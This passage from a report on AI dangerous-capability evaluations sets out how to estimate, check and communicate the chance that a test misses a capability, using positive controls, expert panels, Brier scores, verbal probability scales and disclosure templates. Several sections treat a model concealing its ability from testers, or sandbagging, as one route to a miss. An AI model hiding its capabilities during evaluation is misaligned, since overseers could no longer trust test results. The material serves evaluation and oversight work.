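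In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a developer checks software by running it, which leaves 5% doubt, and by analysing its code, which leaves 10%. If the two methods are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%. But if the developer is only 90% confident that they are sufficiently independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% confidence by 0.9 and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from running the software alone. This seems too low. Even if the methods overlapped completely, the doubt would be 5%, so averaging the two cases with weights of 90% and 10% gives a doubt of about 1%.

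### Where the four figures come from

A team can calculate the trials link once it has chosen a success rate and corrected for similar tasks. It can partly measure elicitation by raising the budget, comparing its scores with outside testers' scores, or running a positive control. The control's detection rate covers elicitation and trials together, so it should replace both links, because keeping them as well would count the same weaknesses twice. If the test detects the control 90% of the time, the chain becomes 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 77%, and the miss probability is 23%.

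Estimates for the other two links depend mainly on expert judgement. A control can't show that the testers have thought of every route to harm, and an honest control can't show how often a dishonest model would escape notice. Epidemiologists fill such gaps in the same way. In the model for *Utility of surveillance data for planning for dengue elimination in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*, experts may supply any probability for which there are no data.

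Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting experts' probability estimates while limiting common biases. It is unrelated to the elicitation of a model's abilities. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the practice to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts answer over several rounds and receive anonymous feedback in between. Later methods give more weight to experts with better track records.

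*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step procedure, IDEA, to estimate how much language models at different levels of ability would increase parts of a risk. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess and a range. The group then discusses the estimates, each expert revises theirs, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The procedure aims to reduce overconfidence.

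The discussion can matter more than the averaging. Suppose four experts put the right-task link at 0.95 and a fifth puts it at 0.70, because she knows of a published attack tool that makes the tested skill unnecessary. The average is 0.90, which gives a miss probability of 31%. If the others hear her reason and accept it, they should all move towards 0.70, where the miss probability would be 46%.

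Experts can also share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws. They describe a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

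Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people understand both AI development and the relevant danger, and that the procedures for consulting experts are slow and costly. They considered panels of simulated experts promising. Barrett and colleagues built such a panel from 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. They asked the copies for probabilities in up to five rounds, showing them a summary of the previous answers each time.

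On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and had a better calibration score, meaning its probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely. The panel is also cheap to run and easy for others to repeat. But the questions were general, so the result doesn't show that the panel can judge whether a biology test has missed a route to harm. Fifty copies of one model will also tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with separate knowledge.

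### Checking the estimates against results

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety argument to confidence in a weather forecaster. If one in 20 of her past forecasts of sun was wrong, her next one deserves about 95% confidence. Evaluation teams don't have a comparable track record, but they can start building one.

The quickest check is to secretly plant positive controls, which are models known to have the dangerous capability, among the models the team tests. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which is about people who check the work of automated systems, recommends using new cases whose correct answers others have established independently, and counting false alarms as well as misses. If a team expected to detect 69% of its planted models and detects only 8 of 20, it probably overestimated its detection rate. Planted models test the team only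 on the kinds of capability and concealment that somebody thought to plant.

The team should also record its residual probability for each model it clears, then compare these forecasts with what people discover after release. It can grade each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the model had the capability, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

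| Cleared model | Residual probability | Capability found later? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| B | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| C | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| D | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |

The average score is 0.126. A team that had given 1% for all four models would have scored 0.245, because the penalty for being nearly certain about model D far outweighs the team's slightly better scores on the other three.

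This check is slow when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 3.7% of cleared models have the capability. One team correctly forecasts 3.7% each time, and an overconfident team forecasts 1%. There is a 47% chance that none of the first 20 cleared models has the capability, in which case the overconfident team gets the better score. For a 95% chance that at least one cleared model is dangerous, there must be 80 of them. A developer that released ten a year would need eight years, by which time its models and tests would have changed. The record will also look too good if a cleared model has the capability but nobody discovers it.

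Teams can learn faster by scoring their forecasts of more common events. For example, they could forecast whether outside testers will beat the team's score by ten percentage points, or whether five times the budget would raise that score. Scoring these forecasts tests a team's judgement about elicitation within weeks, but not its judgement about concealment.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

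The chain itself may contain a mistake, such as a missing link or an error in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility limits how small any estimate of a serious risk can credibly be. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound:

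P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the total chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

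A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers faced as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had run for five years, although their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original.

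Suppose a team reports a residual probability of 0.01% from a 10% prior. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is worthless, in which case the probability returns to 10%, the total is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11%. Adding more trials can't bring the total below 0.1%. The same 1% chance of a flaw would barely change the running example, raising its residual probability from 3.7% to about 3.8%. This limit therefore matters mainly when a developer claims that the risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40.

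An estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for a possible flaw can raise it much more than lower it. For middling probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw might just as well have made the estimate too high as too low. They also allow for a flaw in their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

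Nobody can estimate very accurately how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, so the floor is only a rough figure. Developers can lower the floor by having another group repeat the analysis and by adding arguments that don't depend on the test. For example, the collider's defenders argued that any black holes it created would quickly decay, then showed from the survival of dense stars that even stable ones would pose no danger.

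### The objection that the numbers are invented

Critics say that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks like a measurement. Graydon and Holloway, in a review discussed by Bloomfield and Rushby, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one case, when they cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

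The chain avoids that error. If the right-task link falls to 0.01%, the chance of detection falls below 0.01%. But the formula can still give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious but unquantified concerns about seals in cold weather.

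*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and also needs a justification. Suppose a board believes that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe one, and it wants to minimise the expected loss. It should then release the model only if the residual probability is below 1%. If it releases the model without discussing any probability, it is still acting as if the probability were below 1%.

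This reply shows that boards can't avoid a number, but the number they use may still be unreliable. Barrett and colleagues report that, in earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves urged caution about absolute figures and recommended them mainly for less critical systems. A catastrophic capability is among the most critical risks, so a board has good reason to distrust a bare "31%".

The explicit chain still has two advantages over an unstated number. Critics can dispute a specific input, for example by arguing that the elicitation link should be 0.60, which would make the miss probability 51%. Comparisons between links are also more reliable than the total. Bova and colleagues similarly expect evaluators to learn from the relative strength of their tests even where they can't measure detection rates accurately. In the example, even at the most favourable end of every range, the first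 three links all hold only 91% of the time, so no number of extra trials could bring the miss probability below about 9%.

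## How readers understand a risk given in words, numbers or ranges

An evaluation team can make a sound estimate and still mislead the board that reads it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and authorised the invasion.

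### Words such as "very unlikely"

Some organisations try to prevent such misunderstandings by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10% and "very likely" for those above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms this way. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term.

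| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely", more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". The table of definitions helped only slightly. Numbers beside the terms reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Double negatives in some of the sentences might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

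The volunteers came from one university community, but the same pattern appeared in a similar survey that Budescu, Por and colleagues ran in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). The survey drew almost 11,000 responses, and people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the term.

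American intelligence agencies have a different scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The table shows where some figures from the running example would fall.

| Term | Range | Figure from the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Residual probability with a 10% prior (3.7%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | |
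| Unlikely | 20–45% | Miss probability (31%); residual probability with a 50% prior (25.6%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Chance of detecting the capability (69%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

A team could therefore correctly write that its test is "unlikely" to miss the capability, even though the test misses nearly one capable model in three. The scale is also too coarse for small risks. If a board will release a model only when the residual probability is below 1%, the scale has no term for the range the board accepts. The two organisations also disagree on "very unlikely", since a 15% risk qualifies under the ODNI scale but not under the IPCC's.

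ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the evidence, and forbids putting a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence. A safety report should separate them too. "The chance is low" describes the model, while "we have low confidence in our elicitation" describes the test. A reader who confuses the two could take a weak test as a sign that the danger is small.

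In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of presenting the ODNI definitions. They showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one.

| Presentation | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No definitions | 32% |
| Link to a table | 39% |
| Definition appears when the reader points at the term | 40% |
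| Numbers in brackets after the term | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it. A developer that defines "low risk" in an appendix should therefore expect many readers to use their own definition. Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety reports, which usually express reassuring findings in negative terms such as "unlikely".

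### What a coarse scale loses

A number is worth reporting only if it contains information that a word would lose. Friedman and colleagues tested whether it does, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers calculated Brier scores, which are higher when forecasts are less accurate, then recalculated them after replacing each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category.

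| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, best forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ODNI terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, roughly "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters were the top 2% in each year. Their average percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with, and partly because a few questions pulled up the average. When forecasts were rounded to three categories, their median loss was 54.7%. Even so, rounding reduced accuracy most for the most accurate forecasters.

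Rounding forecasts to the seven ODNI terms made forecasters as a whole only slightly less accurate, so the study is a strong argument against scales with two or three levels, but only a weak one for reporting 31% instead of 30%. When the researchers rounded all forecasts below about 14% to a single value, the average error rose by 3.4%, but the median error fell slightly. The best forecasters' average error on such forecasts rose by 85.8%. A team with a good forecasting record may therefore be able to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, but other teams shouldn't assume they can.

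These forecasts were made on average 76 days before the events were settled, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Evaluation teams rarely find out whether they missed a capability, so their estimates may support less precision. Friedman and colleagues found that an hour of training in probability and working in a team were associated with finer useful distinctions, while education and skill with numbers were not. Evaluation teams could adopt both the training and the teamwork.

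### Counts and framing

A percentage doesn't show which group it refers to, so a hurried reader can mistake the 31% for the chance that a cleared model is dangerous. Natural frequencies avoid this by counting cases within a stated group: "Of every 100 models that have this capability, 31 would pass our test." In this form, the residual probability is "of every 841 models that pass, 31 have the capability".

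The advantage in this example comes from arithmetic, but analysts also have to be willing to use the format. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit printed chances out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff at first objected that numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the format, and the head of the trial reported that judgements received more attention. The trial shows that analysts can work with the format, but it doesn't show that readers understood it better than percentages.

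A count such as "31 of every 100 models" can also mislead, because it may sound as if the team tested 100 capable models when it actually multiplied four estimates. The team should write "we estimate that about 31 would pass" and name any real positive controls separately.

"The test catches 69%" and "the test misses 31%" are equivalent, but the first framing draws attention to the test's successes and the second to its failures. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of helping as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. That experiment compared words, and people who are good with numbers are less susceptible to framing, so the effect on a board that reads "69%" may be smaller.

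Framing also changes how large an improvement looks. If better elicitation reduces the number of dangerous models missed from 31 to 20 in every 100, the team can report that it catches 16% more of them or that it misses 35% fewer. A report should give both counts before and after: "Of every 100 dangerous models, the old test caught 69 and missed 31; the new one catches 80 and misses 20."

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

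Developers may fear that readers will trust a report less if it gives a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Average trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 among those who saw only the figure, 4.31 among those who also saw a numerical range, and 3.51 among those who also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

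Across the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). A verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw a real article about unemployment. Those who saw a range considered the figure less certain, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians was not significantly lower.

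The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the verbal warning also gave less information. Readers couldn't tell whether "somewhat higher" meant 1% or 50%. Some of the ranges were wide, such as 17,000 to 215,000 for a fall in unemployment of 116,000, but participants read them as official figures on familiar subjects. A developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk depends far more on judgement, and its range may include both reassuring and alarming values. The experiments therefore weaken the case for hiding a range, but they can't show how a board or the public would react to a developer's range.

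### "Low", "very low" and "cannot rule out"

Statements about AI risk in 2026 often use phrases of the kind these experiments tested. The risks they describe differ.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot rule out" | OpenAI's August statement about Astra, before it classified the model | The model reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks |
| "very low but not negligible" | METR's second review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | A catastrophe caused by the model's misaligned actions |
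| "low", previously "very low" | Anthropic's August risk report | Harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings |

None of these phrases gives a probability or refers to the chance that a test missed a biological capability. A developer can call the risk "low" because it trusts its safeguards, even if it believes that the model probably has the capability. A report should therefore state separately how likely the capability is, how likely harm would be if the model had it, and how much the safeguards reduce that harm.

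"Cannot rule out" is the least informative of the three because it is compatible with any probability above zero. In the running example, the team can't rule out the capability whether the residual probability is 3.7% or 25.6%, and no finite number of trials would change that. Readers could learn something from OpenAI's phrase because it came with a decision to investigate further, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 2% or 60%. A developer should say what probability would count as ruling the capability out and how far the current estimate is above it.

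Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" shows readers that the stated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold. The ODNI scale doesn't help, because it defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and a developer that calls a risk of catastrophe "very low" presumably means something well below that. The experiments above didn't test these exact phrases, but if people can't agree on "very unlikely" when a definition is one click away, they probably won't agree on "very low" without one.

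### The objection that a number conveys false precision

Many intelligence analysts object to percentages because a number can make a guess look like a calculation. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook author who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than stronger conviction. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief argues that the official scale is cumbersome and that customers often need to know only that an event is "likely". That may be true of a quick telephone call, but it is less persuasive when a board has to decide whether a small risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

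The objection is right about a bare "31%", because two of the four estimates behind it depend mainly on expert judgement and nobody could defend the difference between 31% and 33%. But if the report says "unlikely" instead, each reader has to guess a number, and the experiments show how widely those guesses differ. Mellers, who co-wrote Friedman's study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that words and overly coarse scales made forecasts less accurate.

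A range given with its basis addresses the objection better than either alternative. In the running example, the miss probability is 10% with all four links at their most favourable values and 68% with all four at their least favourable. These are "very unlikely" and "likely" on the ODNI scale, so any single term would hide most of the uncertainty. Readers can also see from the range and its basis that elicitation contributes the most to the uncertainty, which they could not learn from a verbal term.

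The ends of a range can also be falsely precise, since experts chose them by judgement. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend making a statement as precise as the evidence behind it. For the running example, "about 30%, plausibly anywhere from 10% to 70%" would be precise enough for most decisions. The unrounded figures belong in the calculation, where reviewers can check them.

### Keeping both ends of a range

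Readers given a range can choose the number they prefer. If the range is 10% to 68%, an executive who wants to release the model may remember 10%, while an opponent remembers 68%. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017) found that readers' motives and worldviews affected which values within a range they considered likely. Skill with numbers didn't explain the effect, but the effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

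The team should therefore say how likely the different parts of the range are. In *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015), people differed substantially in how they pictured the probabilities within a range. Some may treat every value as equally likely, while others expect the truth to lie near the middle. In the running example, if the four errors are unrelated, the ends of the range are less plausible than the centre, because each end requires all four links to be unusually good or unusually bad together. If one cause could weaken several links, the team should warn that the bad end is more plausible than if the errors were unrelated.

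It should also give the conditions behind each end of the range. A miss probability of 10% requires, among other things, that the testers drew out nearly all of the model's ability, while 68% follows if they did poorly on every link. An executive who cites the 10% then has to defend those conditions. It should also give the consequences across the range. If the board's limit for the residual probability is 5%, the model passes at the favourable end (1.2%) and at the central estimate (3.7%) but fails at the unfavourable end (7.7%). A summary that mentions only the first two results omits the one that might change the decision.

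Teams also have a reason to make their ranges too wide. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people judging forecasts in hindsight tended to blame forecasters less for ranges than for single figures. A range from 1% to 99% would protect a team from almost any blame but be useless to a board. If teams must also give a central estimate, reviewers can score it later.

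### Two statements of the same estimate

Here is a poor way to report the running example's miss probability:

> Extensive testing found no evidence of the capability. Although we cannot rule it out, it is unlikely that we missed it.

Each sentence could be literally true, and the second even uses "unlikely" as ODNI defines it. But readers don't learn how often the test fails, at what level of capability, or how the team knows. Many will also take "unlikely" as a verdict on this model. A better statement is:

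> We estimate that, of every 100 models only just able to give this kind of help to this kind of actor, our test would miss about 31 and catch about 69. The number missed could be as high as 68 if our tasks, elicitation, number of trials and checks for concealment were all weaker than we think, or as low as 10 if all were stronger. We calculated the effect of the number of trials, partly measured the effect of elicitation, and relied on expert judgement for the rest. We put the chance that this model has the capability at about 4%, assuming that one in ten comparable models has it. This differs from the 31 in 100, which is the chance that our test would miss a model that is only just capable.

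## What the report to the release decision-maker should contain

The evaluation team should write its report before testing, while the plan can still change, and update it when the results are in. If a board first hears of the 31% after the model has passed its test, asking for a better test would delay the launch, and nobody can show whether the team decided what would count as a clear result before or after it saw the scores.

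### A first version and an update

The table fills in such a report for the running example, taking hacking as the capability. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and level | Lets an amateur break into a defended company network; the estimate is for a model only just able to do this | Unchanged |
| Planned test | 299 trials; clear if none succeeds | 299 trials run, none succeeded |
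| Miss probability | 31%, plausibly 10% to 68% | Unchanged |
| Basis | Trials calculated, elicitation partly measured, the rest expert judgement | The positive control was detected in 16 of 20 runs |
| Main reason for a miss | Weak elicitation | Unchanged |
| What would change the conclusion | Any success, or 12 or fewer detections of the control | Neither happened |
| Dissent | One expert of five puts the miss probability at 46% | She has not changed her view |
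| Residual probability | Not yet known | 3.7%, from a prior of 10% |

The team should add to the first version rather than overwrite it, so the board can see what changed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for public reports on chemical and biological tests, recommends recording in advance which results would raise a model's risk level. It allows developers to change their interpretation later if they disclose the change.

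The entry on what would change the conclusion lists two results. A single success by the model would show that it can sometimes do the task, and a poor result on the control would show that the team had overrated its test. The team's figures for elicitation and trials imply that the test should detect the control in about 16 of 20 runs. If those figures are right, 12 or fewer detections would happen only about 3% of the time, so the team should withdraw the 31% estimate if the count is that low, even if the new model failed every trial.

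A dissenter should give a number and a reason. In the running example, the board can ask the other experts about the attack tool that led to the fifth expert's estimate. It couldn't do that if the report recorded only that "some staff had concerns". McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to explain how they handled a disagreement, for instance whether senior leaders heard about it before deciding.

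The team must also state which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on, since testers can mistake a refusal for inability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for reporting results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards bear on whether the model has the capability. If the test missed the capability, a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests would still offer some protection, so the results with safeguards give the board some idea of what would happen in that case.

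Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal the most ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suspect that the extra training used to stop a model refusing can also make it less able. A team that tests only the version without safeguards could therefore miss a capability.

### Three plans side by side

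In the first version, the team should also tell the board how much money and time a better test would take. This tradeoff disclosure compares the team's plan with realistic alternatives and gives the cost, delay and miss probability of each. The example figures here are invented too.

| Plan | Extra testing cost | Delay | Miss probability (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test now | None | None | 31% (10–68%) |
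| Two more weeks on elicitation | $150,000 | Two weeks | 23% (7–54%) |
| Two more months with outside evaluators | $2 million | Two months | 12% (5–36%) |

The board also needs to know what each plan improves. The miss probabilities above come from the estimates below. Each range runs from the result with all four links at their best values to the result with all four at their worst.

| Link | Test now | Two more weeks | Two more months |
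|---|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.90 (0.75–0.97) | 0.90 (0.75–0.97) | 0.95 (0.88–0.98) |
| No undetected concealment | 0.95 (0.80–0.99) | 0.95 (0.80–0.99) | 0.97 (0.85–0.99) |
| Adequate elicitation | 0.85 (0.60–0.95) | 0.95 (0.85–0.98) | 0.97 (0.90–0.99) |
| Enough trials | 0.95 (0.90–0.99) | 0.95 (0.90–0.99) | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) |

The main reason for a miss is weak elicitation if the team tests now, and the choice of task under both longer plans. After two more weeks of elicitation, another two would achieve little, because even perfect elicitation would leave a 19% chance of a miss. The third plan does better mainly because outsiders write tasks for routes the team overlooked.

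A board that sees only the 31% can only accept or reject it. If it sees all three rows and still decides to test now, the minutes will show that it knowingly accepted eight extra percentage points of risk to save two weeks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the losses from a missed capability and from a two-week delay would be, which the team can't determine from its test results.

The team could abuse the table by adding an unreasonably expensive third plan to make the second look moderate, or by leaving out a cheap improvement that would delay the launch. Every row should therefore be a plan that the team could start tomorrow, and a reviewer from outside the project should be able to add a row. The figures in the later rows are less certain than those in the first because they depend on a forecast of how much the extra work will help. If the board picks the second plan, the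 team can check part of its forecast two weeks later by comparing the new elicitation scores with the old ones.

The table gives the delay in weeks, not lost revenue, because evaluators rarely know what a week's delay costs the company, and the people who do know usually want to launch. If the board wants a monetary figure, the report should name the department that supplied it.

### Who should supply the prior probability

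The residual probability depends on a prior that no test result can provide. Here is how the three plans compare under different priors, assuming a 10% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Prior probability | Test now | Two more weeks | Two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 11.8% |

The prior matters more here than the choice of plan. Suppose the board releases a model only if the residual probability is below 1%. None of the three plans meets that threshold with a prior of 10%, but even the quickest and weakest test meets it with a prior of 2%. Someone who wants to launch would find it much easier to argue for a lower prior than to improve the test.

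The evaluation team knows the model best, but it has usually seen early scores before anyone asks it for a prior. If the team lowers the prior because of those scores and then counts them again as part of the test, it reassures the board twice with the same evidence. The executives responsible for the launch have an interest in a low prior. The board members have the authority to choose the prior, but most can't judge how far a new model is likely to have advanced.

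It would be better for a small panel outside the launch team to set the prior before testing starts. The panel could use earlier models' results, the computing power used in training, and scores on general benchmarks outside the test, and it should record which of these it used. The board could still change the prior, but it would have to record the change and the reason. Because the panel's prior is also a judgement, the report should give the residual probability for at least one higher and one lower prior, as in the table.

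### Which figure should come first

Busy readers will remember one number, so the team has to choose between the miss probability and the residual probability for its first line.

The miss probability describes the team's own work. It needs no prior, the team can partly check it with controls, and it changes when the test improves. Its main drawback is that hurried readers may mistake it for the chance that the product is dangerous. The report should also give the false-alarm rate next to it.

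The residual probability is more relevant to the board's decision, but anyone who can get the prior lowered can reduce the residual probability without running any tests.

The two versions of the report can lead with different figures. Before testing, the board is choosing a test, so the miss probability should come first. After a clear result, the board is deciding about one model, so the residual probability should come first, with the prior in the same sentence and the miss probability in the next. If the panel and the board can't agree on a prior, the miss probability should still come first, because it is then the only one of the two figures they share.

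### What two published templates ask for

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, test construction, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores and interpretation of results. A public report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by honestly describing a bad test.

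Several of the standard's criteria bear directly on misses. One covers what score would "rule out" the capability and whether the developer chose it beforehand. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. Other criteria cover the prompts, tools and computing limits, and results under different conditions. In another invented example, one model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation and 63.7% with better tools, more computing time and the best of five answers. If the 60% limit applied to that test, the first score would rule out the capability and the second would not.

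STREAM also asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues included this because some developers have allowed only hours or days.

Kaur's template for tests that found nothing is more mathematical and has 22 fields. These include the detection rate on a positive control, the false-alarm rate, the required strength of evidence, and the prior odds and loss ratio used to set that requirement. With the same loss ratio, cutting the prior from 50% to 10% reduces the required strength of evidence to one ninth, so a reader needs to see the prior to judge whether the requirement was demanding.

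Kaur also includes a field for the strongest claim that the test supports. A laboratory whose model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts may claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards safety when testing for a dangerous rate of one in 100, but only an upper bound of one in 174 on the rate of harmful answers when testing for a dangerous rate of one in 10,000. Where no test of feasible size could give useful reassurance, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

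| Item | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Threat that the test addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Details of elicitation | Yes | Type of procedure only |
| Detection rate on a positive control | No | Yes |
| Prior probability | No | Yes, as odds |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Yes | Only as a standard of evidence |
| Dissent | Yes | No |
| Miss probability from all causes together | No | No |
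| Cost and delay of other test plans | No | No |

Neither template asks for the last item, though both come close. STREAM suggests that developers mention cost when they explain why they have no human scores for comparison. Kaur's loss ratio includes the loss from needless delay, but only as one side of the ratio. A developer could complete either template in full without reporting that two more weeks would have cut the miss probability from 31% to 23%.

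That omission is reasonable in a public standard, since developers write these reports after they have chosen a test, but a board needs the information earlier. STREAM's criteria on elicitation and dissent, combined with Kaur's fields for detection rates and the prior, would supply most of the rest of the report to the board. Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting what a laboratory already has. That seems optimistic for the false-alarm rate, which Kaur also calls the harder of the two rates to estimate.

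### What developers disclosed in 2025

The virology scores for o3 and o1 described earlier come from a wider audit. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write the STREAM standard, checked three reports from spring 2025 against it. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then met to settle their differences. The team also sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

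Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No single test came close to meeting all 16, even partly. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. Each company could therefore have improved its report by copying what the others did better.

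No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain which combination of results would have changed its verdict. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues would accept a published set of results that would indicate substantially higher risk. They don't ask for rigid rules, so the developer could revise the set later.

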